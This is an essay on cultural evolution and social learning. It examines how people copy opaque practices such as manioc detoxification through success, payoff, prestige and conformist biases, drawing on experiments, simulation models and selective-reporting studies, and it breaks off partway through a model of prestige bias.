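# Copying the successful, the prestigious and the majority when no one can see why a practice works

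## What does it mean to copy a practice that nobody understands?

Cultural evolution is the study of how skills, customs and beliefs change as people pass them on. The field draws on anthropology, psychology and biology. Its basic distinction is between individual learning, in which a person finds out what works by trial or reasoning, and social learning, in which a person acquires a behaviour or belief from somebody else. Much of the theory deals with social learners who cannot tell why a practice works, or even whether it does, and so judge it by who follows it. They may copy whoever has done well, whoever others look up to, or whatever most people do.

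### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root native to the Americas, and its bitter varieties are poisonous. The plant's cells contain two chemicals, linamarin and linamarase. As The Conversation explains, they react when chewing or crushing breaks the cells, releasing cyanide gas and other toxic compounds. Large doses kill, and long exposure permanently damages the nervous system. Most indigenous growers in Amazonia still prefer the more toxic varieties. According to *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, a study of the Tukanoan people of the north-west Amazon, these varieties yield more, and Tukanoan women choose varieties mainly for the food they make.

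The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made Tukanoan cooking a standard example in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) quotes the passage at length. The women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid and drink it. They let the fibre and starch stand for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day. Grating breaks up the roots as chewing would, so the cyanide forms and has time to escape before anyone eats them.

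Suppose a cook drops the tedious parts and just boils the roots. Boiling removes or reduces the bitterness and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning, so she would probably conclude that the short method is safe. It also leaves her more time for her children. Enough cyanide stays in the food to harm a family that lives on it, but the damage takes years or decades to appear, as goitre (a swelling of the neck) or nerve disease. Even then she would have little reason to suspect the cooking, because most people around her have eaten manioc for years with no visible effect. A girl who learns the long method from her mother is no better informed, because the method works and she has hardly ever seen a case of poisoning.

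The toxicology supports the claim that poorly prepared manioc can cause slow harm, with some qualifications. Researchers link residual cyanide in the diet to tropical ataxic neuropathy, a nerve disorder, and to goitre, though selenium deficiency also contributes to goitre. The harm can also be easy to notice, as researchers report frequent acute poisoning in some parts of Africa that depend on manioc, and epidemics where the crop is new.

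Henrich also uses Africa to argue that the processing methods are hard for households to rediscover on their own. At the start of the seventeenth century, Portuguese traders brought manioc to West Africa without the methods for processing it. The crop spread widely, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem there hundreds of years later. Some African groups did develop effective methods, but Henrich says those methods are spreading slowly.

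Members of an 1860 expedition across Australia made the same mistake, and it harmed them faster. Henrich recounts in *A Cultural Species* that Robert Burke and his companions ran out of supplies and began eating bread made from the spores of nardoo, a fern they had seen Aboriginal people use. They had copied the ingredient and the bread but not the processing in between. They ate what seemed to be enough but grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died, apparently of both poisoning and starvation. A third man, King, survived because the Yantruwanta took him in.

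Henrich describes the steps of such procedures as "causally opaque". From here on, an opaque practice means one whose users cannot see or work out which steps produce the result. A learner therefore cannot tell the essential steps from the useless ones. Arrow-making in Tierra del Fuego, another of Henrich's cases, takes fourteen steps, seven tools and six materials, and a right-handed archer must use feathers from the left wing of the bird. The choice of wing may affect the arrow's flight, but an apprentice has no easy way to find out, and so copies every step.

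How opaque is manioc processing, really? Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, accept that cyanide falls at every stage, as the anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured, and that the Tukanoans do not know the chemistry. They deny that the cooks are acting on faith. The laborious early steps have effects that anyone can notice, since they make the food less bitter and stop it from causing violent sickness. The later step, letting the pulp stand, costs time but almost no effort. Mercier and Morin wrote to Dufour to ask whether it changed the taste, and she answered that the delay improves fermentation and gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that people prefer. (They write as if the resting followed the boiling. In Henrich's description the women boil only the liquid, but the objection survives the correction.)

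This is a good objection, but Mercier and Morin concede that it does not settle the matter. The Tukanoans may like sour bread because they grew up with it, in which case the copying came before the taste. Mercier and Morin suggest giving people from several cultures bread from rested and unrested pulp to see which they prefer, but they report no result. A reader of their essay raised another case, from the book *Factfulness* by the physician Hans Rosling. In 1981, Rosling traced an outbreak of paralysis to farmers who had sold their processed cassava at record prices and gone home to eat raw roots. Everyone there had always known that the root needed three days' treatment. Mercier replied that this looked like acute poisoning, where people can plausibly learn the reason for the treatment, whereas Henrich's argument rests on the last processing steps, whose benefit is long delayed.

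I think that is the right place to draw the line. Manioc processing is fairly transparent with respect to bitterness and vomiting, but opaque with respect to goitre and nerve damage, whether people keep the last step out of faith or because they like sourdough.

### One village, two recipes

In a hypothetical village of a hundred households, everyone lives on bitter manioc. Seventy households use the long method, and the other thirty scrape the manioc, boil it and eat it the same evening. A young woman setting up her own household has to choose between the two methods.

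If she relied on individual learning, she would try both, notice that both remove the bitterness and that nobody falls ill, and choose the shorter one.

She might instead pick a household at random and cook as it does. This is unbiased copying, and it gives her a seventy per cent chance of adopting the long method. If every newcomer did the same, the split would stay at seventy to thirty, apart from chance variation. The literature uses random copying as its baseline and calls any systematic departure from it a "bias". The word does not imply error, since a learner may have good reason to favour healthy households.

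Success bias means copying the person with the best record or outcomes. Researchers call the person a learner copies the demonstrator, or the model. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, tie success bias to a particular domain, a field of skill or knowledge such as hunting. The young woman would look for the household with the sturdiest children and the fullest stores and prepare manioc as that household does. She cannot tell whether the cooking contributes to the household's success, because the family may just have better soil. For the first ten years, the households that use the short method might even look more prosperous, since they have extra hours every day to work in the garden.

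Payoff bias is easy to confuse with copying successful people. A learner with this bias copies the behaviour that she saw had the best results, whoever was doing it. She would ignore which family is thriving overall and compare the recipes by their taste, the labour they took and who was sick afterwards. The short recipe does better over one season, and she would see that the long one does better over thirty years only if someone had kept track of the results.

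Both of these rules need some evidence of results, and often there is little. Jiménez and Mesoudi give the example of hunting large, widely scattered game, where the meat a man brings home depends on much besides his skill. Learners can then fall back on prestige, which is the respect, attention and deference that people give freely rather than under threat. Prestige bias means copying the people others defer to, because that deference is an indirect sign of success. Henrich and Francisco Gil-White developed this idea into a theory in 2001. In the village, the young woman watches whose hearth the other women visit for advice. She relies on their judgment, without assessing the cooking or even the health of the cook's family herself.

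Finally, she might copy the majority. Conformist transmission means adopting the most common behaviour with a probability greater than its share of the population. If seventy per cent of households use the long method, someone who copies a household at random has a seventy per cent chance of adopting it, while a conformist might have an eighty-five per cent chance. Conformity serves her well here only because the example assumes that most households use the safe method. In a village where only five households had just worked out how to remove the poison, conformity would make others less likely to adopt their method than random copying would, which is one possible reason good methods have spread slowly in Africa.

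### The wheel experiment

If most people imitate, and the few who experiment are likely to conclude that the tedious steps are pointless, how did the long method come to exist? Henrich argues in *A Cultural Species* that it emerged through selection. Learners pay most attention to the most skilful people around them and copy them with occasional errors and innovations. Variants that happen to work better then spread further, so practices improve over generations without anyone weighing up whether each step is worthwhile.

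Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested part of that claim in Lille and published the result in 2019. They built a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each. Participants could set each weight at any of twelve positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels, and tried to make the wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The speed depends on the wheel's moment of inertia, which is how hard it is to spin, and on its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while moving the top or right-hand weight outwards shifts the centre of mass and gives a better start. Moving a weight outwards also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best wheel is a compromise.

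Participants, mostly students, worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person. They earned money for their successor's performance as well as their own. Participants then took a test of understanding, in which they saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted whether one wheel in each pair would be faster or there would be no difference.

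In the fourteen chains that passed on settings alone, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, against a possible maximum of about 154. The average understanding score barely changed, from 4.6 out of ten at the start to 4.5 at the end, whereas guessing would give 3.3. So the people who built the nearly optimal wheels knew a little about why those wheels were fast, but no more than the people who built the slower ones.

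In another fourteen chains, participants could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and their understanding improved little, if at all. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 32 received one that covered only inertia or only the centre of mass, 18 received one that covered neither, and 6 received one that covered both. People whose theory covered one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they had stopped trying wheels related to the other factor. Passing on an explanation with a practice can therefore narrow what the next learner notices.

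The test of understanding soon drew criticism. Osiurak and colleagues, a group in Lyon, noticed that "no difference", one of the three possible answers, was never correct. They argue in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that participants who assumed each answer came up equally often would have wrongly chosen it about a third of the time. This would limit everyone's scores and could hide a real improvement in understanding. The Lyon group rebuilt the apparatus, wrote two longer tests without the option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. With these changes, understanding increased along with speed.

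Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with ninety people. Wheels again got faster. Scores on the comparison test rose slightly but did not correlate with wheel speed. The researchers also marked the quality of the written theories from 0 to 4. These scores rose by roughly 0.4 points a generation up to the fourth, and they did correlate with faster wheels. The researchers' explanation is that participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. I find this persuasive as an account of the test results. The rise in theory scores is weaker evidence that each builder understood more, since everyone after the first generation had read a predecessor's theory and could improve on it or repeat it.

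The task also limited what there was to understand. Högberg and colleagues point out that participants moved sliders on a screen and never handled the wheel, and some did not at first notice that a real one stood in front of them. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) himself describes the task as a search in a finite space, with two physical effects to exploit and a best solution that cannot be improved, unlike the design of bows and kayaks. The task could bias the result either way, because two effects are few enough for an attentive person to understand, but participants had only five attempts to do so.

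Derex and Boyd's *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far* offers a partial reply, though it predates both replications. They say they claimed only that improvement is "not necessarily tied to individuals' level of understanding", not that reasoning plays no role. They also argue that even if one clever person could work out how to make a kayak from driftwood and sealskin, it would be useless in the Arctic without warm clothes and harpoons, and nobody has time to work out everything. That argument doesn't depend on what the right test of understanding would have found. But the stronger reading of the 2019 result, that technology improves while understanding does not, is now in real doubt.

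The experiment leaves out the choice of whom to copy, which matters a great deal in the village. Each participant in Lille saw the work of one predecessor, with accurate speeds attached, whereas the young woman has a hundred households to choose from and no such measurements. Every copying rule she could use replaces a question about the practice (does the pulp need to stand for two days?) with a question about people (who is thriving, whom do others consult, what do most of them do?). Payoff bias is a partial exception, since she still judges the recipe, but by its results for other people. The replacement helps only if the cue is associated with what she wants to know, and the strength of that association is the cue's validity. How valid are success, deference and sheer numbers as cues, and what weakens their validity?

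## Can success show whose practice works when results are noisy?

Copying the best performer works well when results depend mainly on what people do. Suppose twenty households plant manioc on identical soil, and the harvest depends only on the planting method. The household with the biggest harvest then has the best method in the village, and a newcomer who copies it benefits from twenty trials without running any herself. If weather also raises or lowers each harvest, by about the same amount whatever the method, the top household is still more likely to have a good method than a household picked at random. Copying the best performer becomes less reliable when some practices depend on luck much more than others.

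### A lucky winner

Suppose ten people use a safe practice that always yields 10. Another ten use a risky practice that yields 40 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. A newcomer watches for one season and copies whoever did best. If any risky user gets lucky, the best result comes from the risky practice. The chance that all ten are unlucky is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the newcomer adopts the worse practice about 65 per cent of the time. If she had copied someone at random, she would have adopted it half the time.

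The mistake also compounds if newcomers replace the twenty people one by one and each copies the winner of a new season. The risky practice tends to spread until sixteen or seventeen people follow it, and by then the group's average yield has fallen from 7 to about 5.

In this example, watching for longer before copying the person with the best average at first makes the choice of whom to copy worse, and improves it only if the watching continues for long enough.

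| Seasons averaged | Lucky seasons a risky user needs to beat 10 | Chance that the top performer uses the risky practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 3 | 52% |
| 30 | 8 | 8% |
| 50 | 13 | 1% |

Over three seasons, at least one of the ten almost always has a win, and a single win still gives that person an average of 13.3. The risky users' averages fall towards 4 only over a long record, and few learners can wait thirty seasons before deciding how to farm.

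Theorists often leave noise out of their models. In the model in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026), people make many rounds of predictions before anyone copies anyone else, so each person's payoff has settled at its long-run average. Person A then copies person B with probability 1/(1 + exp(s(f_A − f_B))), where f_A and f_B are their average payoffs and s sets how much payoffs matter. If s is 1, a
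safe user with an average of 10 would copy a risky user with an average of 4 in about one of every four hundred meetings. This simplification is reasonable for some purposes, but it means the model can't show people copying someone who was only lucky.

### Comparing practices instead of people

The newcomer can do much better with a single season's results if she compares the average result for each practice. The ten users of the risky practice average more than 10 only if at least three of them get lucky, which happens 7 per cent of the time. She would therefore choose the wrong practice 7 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent if she used the same twenty results to find the most successful person and copied them.

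Baldini (2013) calls these rules "Imitate the Best" and "Compare Means" in *Two success-biased social learning strategies*, and asks when each does worse than copying at random. Imitate the Best does worst when inferior practices sometimes pay very well, as they do here. Compare Means does worst when the best practice is usually common already.

The second weakness is less intuitive, but changing the numbers in the example shows it. Suppose seventeen people use the safe practice and three the risky one. A single lucky result among the three gives them an average of at least 13.3, which is enough for a newcomer who compares averages to adopt the risky practice. This happens 27 per cent of the time, whereas random copying would lead her to the risky practice only 15 per cent of the time. The rare practice gains this advantage because an average of few results varies widely. If nineteen people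 use the risky practice and one the safe one, comparing averages leads her to the safe practice 96 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for random copying. The rule is therefore very good at spreading a good practice that few people have found, but rather poor at protecting one that most people already follow.

Baldini (2012), in *Success-biased social learning*, finds that success bias inherently favours rare variants, so it does worse than random copying when payoffs are even mildly random and the best variant is common. When the two rules competed in an evolutionary model, success bias failed to replace random copying if selection was fairly weak or the environment relatively stable, and sometimes it failed to become established at all. The result for stable environments makes sense, because a good practice has had time to become common there.

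Baldini adds that learners could use how common a practice is as information. The simulations in *Meta-control of social learning strategies* (2021) support this for all-or-nothing rewards. Conformist learners earned more than success-based learners, and their lead grew as the two options' chances of giving a reward became more similar. However, the conformists depended on individual learners having already made the better option the more common one.

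### Schlag's rule

In 1998 the economist Karl Schlag studied what a learner should do after seeing only one other person's latest result, and arrived at a rule called proportional imitation. The learner compares results with someone met at random. If the other person did better, the learner switches to that person's practice with a probability proportional to the gap between the two results. Otherwise, the learner changes nothing.

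In the twenty-person example, the largest possible gap is 40, so someone who is 30 behind can switch with probability 30/40. A safe user who meets a risky one finds that he was lucky one time in ten, and so switches 0.1 × 30/40 = 7.5 per cent of the time. A risky user who meets a safe one is 10 behind nine times in ten, and so switches 0.9 × 10/40 = 22.5 per cent of the time. The difference of 15 percentage points equals the gap between the two practices' averages divided by the largest possible gap, or (10 − 4)/40.

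This holds for any two practices with bounded payoffs. A large win makes people much more likely to adopt a practice, but it happens rarely. Small shortfalls are common, but each makes people only slightly more likely to leave. Weighted by how often they occur, these effects add up to the difference between the two practices' average payoffs, so the population drifts towards the practice with the higher average even though nobody calculates an average or remembers last season.

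A cruder rule, switching whenever the other person did better, would work even faster in this example. But it fails when a practice usually does slightly better and occasionally does much worse. Suppose one practice always yields 10, while the alternative yields 11 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 9.9. Under the crude rule, 90 per cent of steady users who meet someone using the alternative switch to it, and only 10 per cent of alternative users who meet a steady user switch the other way. Under proportional imitation, the figures are 8.2 per cent and 9.1 per cent, so the steady practice, which is better on average, slowly gains. The short manioc recipe is a similar gamble, except that the loss comes decades later.

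The rule works slowly. In a large population split evenly between the safe and risky practices, one round of meetings would raise the safe share to about 54 per cent. The learner also needs to see how large the other person's payoff was, not just who did better. And she needs to meet people at random, because the calculation no longer holds if she mostly hears about winners.

### When the very best result is a bad sign

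In the twenty-person example, anyone with a yield of 40 must be using the worse practice, because the safe one never yields that much. A learner who knew the possible yields of each practice would ignore the winner and copy the people just below.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, show that the most successful people can have less expected ability than those just below them. This can happen when success feeds on itself, as when a popular song gets more airplay and so becomes more popular. If musicians differ only modestly in talent but greatly in how much early luck boosts their later success, the biggest hits go mainly to those who get the largest boost. The highest expected talent is then a little below the top. Denrell and Liu say this depends on whether skill could produce the extreme result or whether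 it requires luck, a condition quoted in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. Luck can't make an ordinary runner the fastest in the world, so copying a champion sprinter's training is safer than copying a lottery winner's way of choosing numbers.

Liu later examined 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top twenty, its next single peaked, on average, between 40 and 45. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. This fits the model, but chart position measures popularity, and a disappointing second single doesn't necessarily mean that the musician has little talent.

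The same difficulty arises in judging forecasters. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgment. Cautious forecasters seldom predict extreme events, so people who make wild predictions are over-represented among those who get one right.

Repeated selection also doesn't necessarily separate the skilled from the lucky. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens model performance as skill plus noise, with no link between skill and risk-taking. Even so, the average skill of those who survive successive rounds can rise at first and later fall.

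### Failures that nobody hears about

The calculations so far assume that the learner sees failures as well as wins. Suppose instead that unlucky users of the risky practice say nothing about their results. The learner then hears only from people for whom it yielded 40. If she compares averages, she picks the risky practice whenever anyone has won with it, so her chance of error rises from 7 per cent back to 65 per cent.

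*Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias* applies this reasoning to companies. If 999 of 1,000 start-ups fail and one grows as large as Google, people discuss that one and hardly notice the rest. The paper's model of risk-taking also assumes that observers do not correct for the failures they never saw.

The best evidence that the distortion can be large comes from medicine. In *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014) collected 1,359 Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book. They compared the 587 reviews that gave both a weight change and a duration with clinical trials in which participants received the same book. At six months, the average reviewer had lost about 25 kilograms and the average trial participant about 7. Among reviewers, 64 out of 69 (93 per cent) reported losing at least 10 kilograms, compared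 with 19 out of 71 women (27 per cent) in the trial whose individual data the researchers could obtain.

The researchers considered whether fake reviews could explain the gap. They reasoned that paid reviews would cluster around particular dates, but the exaggeration was similar in every period from 1996 to 2012. Some of the gap may arise because reviewers who describe six months on the diet have presumably stuck to it, while trials also include people who gave up. Someone choosing a diet by its reviews would still get an exaggerated impression of its effect, because the people who gave up are missing from the reviews.

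De Barra and colleagues found a smaller gap for herbal and vitamin fertility pills. There is no good evidence that these pills work. In the first menstrual cycle, 100 of 190 reviewers reported a pregnancy, compared with 129 of 340 women in a German study of couples trying to conceive. The German study excluded couples with known fertility problems and taught the women to time intercourse, which should have raised its pregnancy rate. By the third cycle the difference was no longer statistically significant.

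In three experiments, the team also had about 300 people read reviews of two diet books and choose between them. People strongly preferred the book whose reviews were typical of Amazon over the one whose reviews matched the trial results. But the preference disappeared when the reviews were equally positive and differed only in the weight loss they reported. Readers seem to have responded to the reviewers' enthusiasm and ignored the reported weight loss. The participants did not necessarily want to lose weight, so dieters might pay more attention to the numbers.

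If silence inflated every treatment's reputation equally, the best treatment would still look best. De Barra and colleagues prove that it need not. Write d(x) for the share of patients with outcome x, and f(x) for the probability that such a patient tells others, with better outcomes always likelier to come up in conversation. The average outcome a learner hears about is

∫ x d(x) f(x) dx ÷ ∫ d(x) f(x) dx.

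For any treatment whose outcomes vary, a strictly worse treatment could have a higher reported average under some pattern of selective reporting. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 60 would improve without treatment and 40 would get worse. A useful treatment keeps those 40 stable, and they report no change, so it gets a reputation for helping 60 per cent of its users. Under a useless treatment, the 40 get worse and don't report it, so everyone who does report has improved. Deaths can have the same effect, because a doctor who bleeds his weakest patients to death may remember mainly the survivors.

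Useless remedies can spread even when people copy without judging results. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, assume that sick people copy remedies without bias and may later abandon one that seems not to work. In the simplest version, people use a remedy only while they are ill, so once it cures them, they stop demonstrating it to others.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each patient wins one convert for every month of using a remedy. An effective remedy cures people in a month on average and nobody abandons it, so it gains one convert per patient. With a useless remedy, the illness lasts two months on average, and patients who have not recovered give up after four months on average. They therefore stop using it at a rate of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 per month, which gives 1.33 months of use and 1.33 converts per patient. The useless remedy spreads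 faster because patients stay ill, and so keep using it, for longer. If they gave up after one month on average, it would gain only 0.67 converts per patient and the effective remedy would spread faster.

In the model, therefore, useless and even harmful remedies spread best when people recover quickly without help and are slow to abandon a treatment, perhaps because custom supports it or because it took effort to learn. Effective remedies do better when people keep using or recommending them after recovery, or when the illness keeps coming back and patients who recovered can demonstrate the cure again. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that this is why food-processing techniques arouse less controversy than folk medicine. Hunger returns every day, and anyone can see whether a technique produced a meal.

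The argument depends on the assumption of unbiased copying. The researchers acknowledge that if people strongly preferred effective treatments, only those would spread, but they argue that an observer can rarely tell whether a neighbour had the same illness or would have recovered anyway. De Barra and colleagues have shown that what people say about their cures can be unrepresentative, so such talk may not help effective remedies spread.

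### Theories that only seem to work

Random error shrinks with enough observations, as it did in the table at fifty seasons, but some errors persist because the learner keeps judging a practice by the cases in which it happens to do well. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, April 2026) examines this possibility in simulated communities of 20 to 200 scientists.

The scientists explore an artificial world that contains patches of regular structure surrounded by random noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network fitted to the points that scientist samples. Over 300 rounds, the scientists share data and copy parts of one another's networks. Those whose theories fit poorly are the most likely to copy. Success bias, which varies between simulations, determines how strongly they prefer the theories that appear to fit best.

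Louis and Dubova score each theory on perceived success, which is how well it fits the data the scientists have collected, including the data that shaped it, and on actual success, which is how well it predicts new data points from the part of the world it is supposed to explain. Across 2,301 simulations, perceived success exceeded actual success, and the gap grew sharply as the world became more complex. The gap appeared even without social learning, because a flexible network can fit the noise in its own data, and it widened with stronger success bias.

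Success bias had very little effect on the average theory. Its correlation with average actual success was −0.05, which is statistically significant with so many simulations but tiny. It had much larger effects on the worst quarter of theories, which improved as success bias increased (a correlation of 0.36), and on the best quarter, which deteriorated (−0.57). Louis and Dubova attribute the decline among the best theories mainly to reduced diversity. The typical distance between colleagues' predictions was 5.5 under strong success bias, compared with 20.7 under weak bias. Communities whose members all adopted the best available theory had fewer chances to find a better one.

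An optimisation program then adjusted the communities' settings to maximise perceived success. It moved towards strong success bias and large, flexible networks. Compared with communities given random settings, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but the 32nd for actual success. Copying was also about as concentrated on a few scientists as citations are in several real fields, but that is weak evidence that real science works this way, because many other things make citations unequal.

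Louis and Dubova conclude that success bias is not adaptive in science. This conclusion depends on their view that the best scientific theories matter more than the average or the worst. A village of manioc cooks, however, gains much more from nobody using a poisonous recipe than from one exceptionally good recipe. A rule that eliminates the worst practices would therefore serve the village well, provided that the poisoning shows up in the results people compare.

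The model also leaves out several things that might protect real scientists. All members of a community use the same copying strategy, so nobody specialises in doubting popular theories. Each holds one theory at a time and cannot set an idea aside and return to it. They learn only by statistical fitting and, as Louis and Dubova describe the procedure, never hold back data to test a theory before copying it. That omission is important because testing on fresh data is the standard defence against this error. The simulated scientists also know nothing of one another's fame or rank. Louis and Dubova expect such cues to be even noisier than a theory's apparent fit, but their simulations do not test that.

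## When does the deference of others point to real skill?

A newcomer to the manioc village who cannot judge anyone's cooking can still see whose hearth the other women visit. Their visits are a useful cue only if the visitors know something she doesn't. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Henrich and Gil-White explain why the visitors often would.

### Paying for lessons with respect

Some people hunt, heal or cook better than others, so, according to the theory, natural selection favoured learners who could identify the most successful and copy them. But watching from a distance teaches only part of a complicated skill. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that a hunter's success might depend on making bows, aiming, tracking and approaching prey, but also on sleeping well and eating a diet that keeps his eyesight sharp. To learn all of this, an apprentice has to spend a lot of time near the hunter,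 who may see little reason to allow it.

So apprentices show the hunter respect, give him unsolicited help and release him from some social obligations, and in return he lets them stay close. Henrich and Gil-White call this an "information goods" theory, because learners exchange deference for knowledge. They think natural selection also shaped the habit of ingratiating oneself, so learners need not know they are making a bargain.

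Once deference is common, anyone can see who receives the most of it. A child who knows nothing about hunting can decide whom to copy by watching whom the adults defer to. This works only if the adults can recognise skill and defer because of it.

People might defer to someone out of fear rather than respect for their skill. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige from dominance, which is rank gained by using or threatening force. Dominance also exists in other primates, but they think prestige is probably unique to humans, though some researchers report it in other animals. A newcomer who sees people give way to a bully can learn to avoid angering him, but can't tell from their deference who hunts well.

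Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that deferring to the most popular person may not be worthwhile. If forty people court the same hunter, each gets very little of his time. Some evidence suggests that exchanging deference for access to expertise works in small groups. In a study they describe, students did research projects in groups of four, and those who thought they had little expertise gave more help to the members they considered experts. This exchange was associated with better performance on the project. But the study doesn't answer the objection, because few people compete for an expert's time in a group of four.

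### Which cues can people fake?

Jiménez and Mesoudi use "first-order cues" for features of the demonstrator, such as age, confidence, clothes, wealth or job title. Second-order cues are how other learners treat the demonstrator, including how much they watch, copy and defer to that person.

Confidence is among the easiest cues to fake. Groups tend to give confident people higher rank, so someone who overestimates his own knowledge can attract followers who would do better to copy somebody else. Generosity is harder to fake because people can't give away much wealth unless they have it, but they may have inherited it. Other cues depend on the audience. A suit may impress a bank's customers but count against its wearer at a punk concert.

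Deference is much harder to fake, because other people have to give it and can stop when they change their minds. But it can mislead even when no one is faking it, because the people who defer may be following others.

Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, built a simulation to compare the two types of cue. Each of its 100 agents follows one of two practices, 0 or 1. In every round, each agent chooses a demonstrator and adopts that demonstrator's practice, then switches practice at random with a small probability μ, the mutation rate. The simulation shows how each type of cue affects the spread of practices, but it can't show whether prestige leads people to good practices, because neither practice is better than the other.

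A number ξ sets how strongly prestige matters. At ξ = 0, agents choose demonstrators at random, and as ξ rises they increasingly favour those with high prestige. A rule that behaves in this way gives agent k, whose prestige is v_k, the following chance of being the one chosen:

q_k = v_k^ξ ÷ (v_1^ξ + v_2^ξ + … + v_100^ξ).

In the first-order version, ten agents have a fixed prestige of 10 and the other ninety have a fixed prestige of 1. Under the formula above with ξ = 1, the ten prestigious agents together receive 100/190, or about 53 per cent, of the choices, which is about 5 per cent each. In the second-order version, every agent starts with a prestige of 1, and from then on its prestige is the number of times others have chosen it.

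At a mutation rate of 0.0005, or about one random switch in the whole population every twenty rounds, the versions behaved similarly. One practice quickly took over almost completely, and occasionally the other replaced it. At a rate of 0.01, or about one switch per round, the versions behaved differently. With fixed prestige, both practices stayed in use and neither became established. With prestige based on earlier choices, one practice still took over, but the dominant practice changed far more often, and sometimes more than 80 per cent of agents switched in a single round.

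Nakata and colleagues attribute this to unequal influence. When nearly everyone copies the same agent, a random change in that agent's behaviour spreads to nearly everyone in the next round, whereas a change by one of ten equally influential agents does not affect many others. They add that fixed but very unequal prestige would probably have the same effect. In their second-order version, almost everyone permanently chose one demonstrator, which they admit is unrealistic.

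A population gets little benefit from its size when everyone copies the same person. A hundred people who all copy one cook depend on her judgment alone, and if she drops a step from the manioc recipe, they will all drop it too.

### How prestige can grow without skill

In Henrich and Gil-White's account, deference arises from existing differences in skill. But *Emergence of Hierarchy in Networked Endorsement Dynamics* (Kawakatsu, Chodrow and colleagues, 2020) shows that a lasting hierarchy can form without any differences in skill.

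In their model, people repeatedly endorse one another, and the group gradually forgets old endorsements. If A(t) is the table of who has endorsed whom and Δ(t) holds the latest endorsements, then

A(t + 1) = λA(t) + (1 − λ)Δ(t),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of memory. A ranking method turns the table into a score for each person. One of the methods they tried is PageRank, the basis of Google's original search ranking, which gives more weight to endorsements from people who themselves have high scores. Person i then endorses person j with a probability proportional to e^u, where

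u = β₁s_j + β₂(s_i − s_j)².

Here s_i and s_j are the two people's scores. A positive β₁ means people prefer to endorse those with high scores, and a negative β₂ means they prefer those whose scores are close to their own. In the model, nobody has any quality apart from past endorsements.

Whether a hierarchy forms depends on β₁. Suppose everyone has a score of 1, and chance raises one person's score by 1 per cent. She then attracts about β₁ per cent more endorsements than average. PageRank, in its usual form, passes on 85 per cent of that advantage to her new score, so her lead becomes 0.85β₁ per cent. The lead grows if β₁ is above 1/0.85, or about 1.18, but below that it shrinks and the group drifts back towards equality. The preference for high scores at this threshold is strong but not absurd, with someone who has a score of 2 being a little over three times as likely to get the next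 endorsement as someone with a score of 1, if closeness doesn't matter.

Just below the threshold, an equal group can stay equal while a group that already has a hierarchy keeps it. Two groups with the same preferences can end up with different structures because of their histories.

Kawakatsu and colleagues fitted the model to four sets of data: hiring among 70 university mathematics departments, fights in two groups of parakeets, and friendships among 17 members of an American student fraternity. All four fell in or near the range where hierarchy sustains itself. Endorsements also tended to go to those a few places higher in the ranking rather than to those at the top. For mathematicians, Kawakatsu and colleagues suggest that low-ranked departments struggle to hire graduates of the highest-ranked ones because there are too few of these graduates. Apprentices who all wanted to learn from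 the same hunter would face a similar shortage.

Prestige among mathematics departments may still reflect real skill, even though the model fits well. A department that trained better mathematicians year after year would also keep placing more of them, and the model can't distinguish this from self-reinforcing fame because it has no term for quality. The model also assumes that everyone knows the whole ranking, an assumption that Kawakatsu and colleagues call a modelling device.

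Prestige can also begin with real skill and stop tracking it. This is the subject of Skinner (2019), in *First-order transition in a model of prestige bias*. Candidates of fixed ability take an exam in each round. The exam is unbiased but imprecise, with a typical error of w. After the first round, the top 5 per cent enter a prestige class. From then on, evaluators combine each candidate's exam score s with what they believe about the candidate's class. If they believe that the class has an average ability of m and a variance of σ², their best estimate is

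estimate = m + k(s − m), where k = σ²/(σ² + w²).

The weight k is the share of a candidate's difference from the class average that evaluators believe is real. If the exam is imprecise, or if evaluators think members of the class are much alike, k is small and the candidate's own performance hardly matters. This reasoning is sensible, and Skinner stresses that it doesn't require bad motives.

Evaluators go wrong when they base their beliefs about the class on the previous round's estimates. Those estimates vary less than the candidates' true abilities, because the formula pulls each estimate towards the average. The next evaluators therefore think the candidates are more alike than they are, and trust the exam less. If σ_x² is the true variance of ability in the class, they take it to be k²(σ_x² + w²), which gives a new and usually smaller k.

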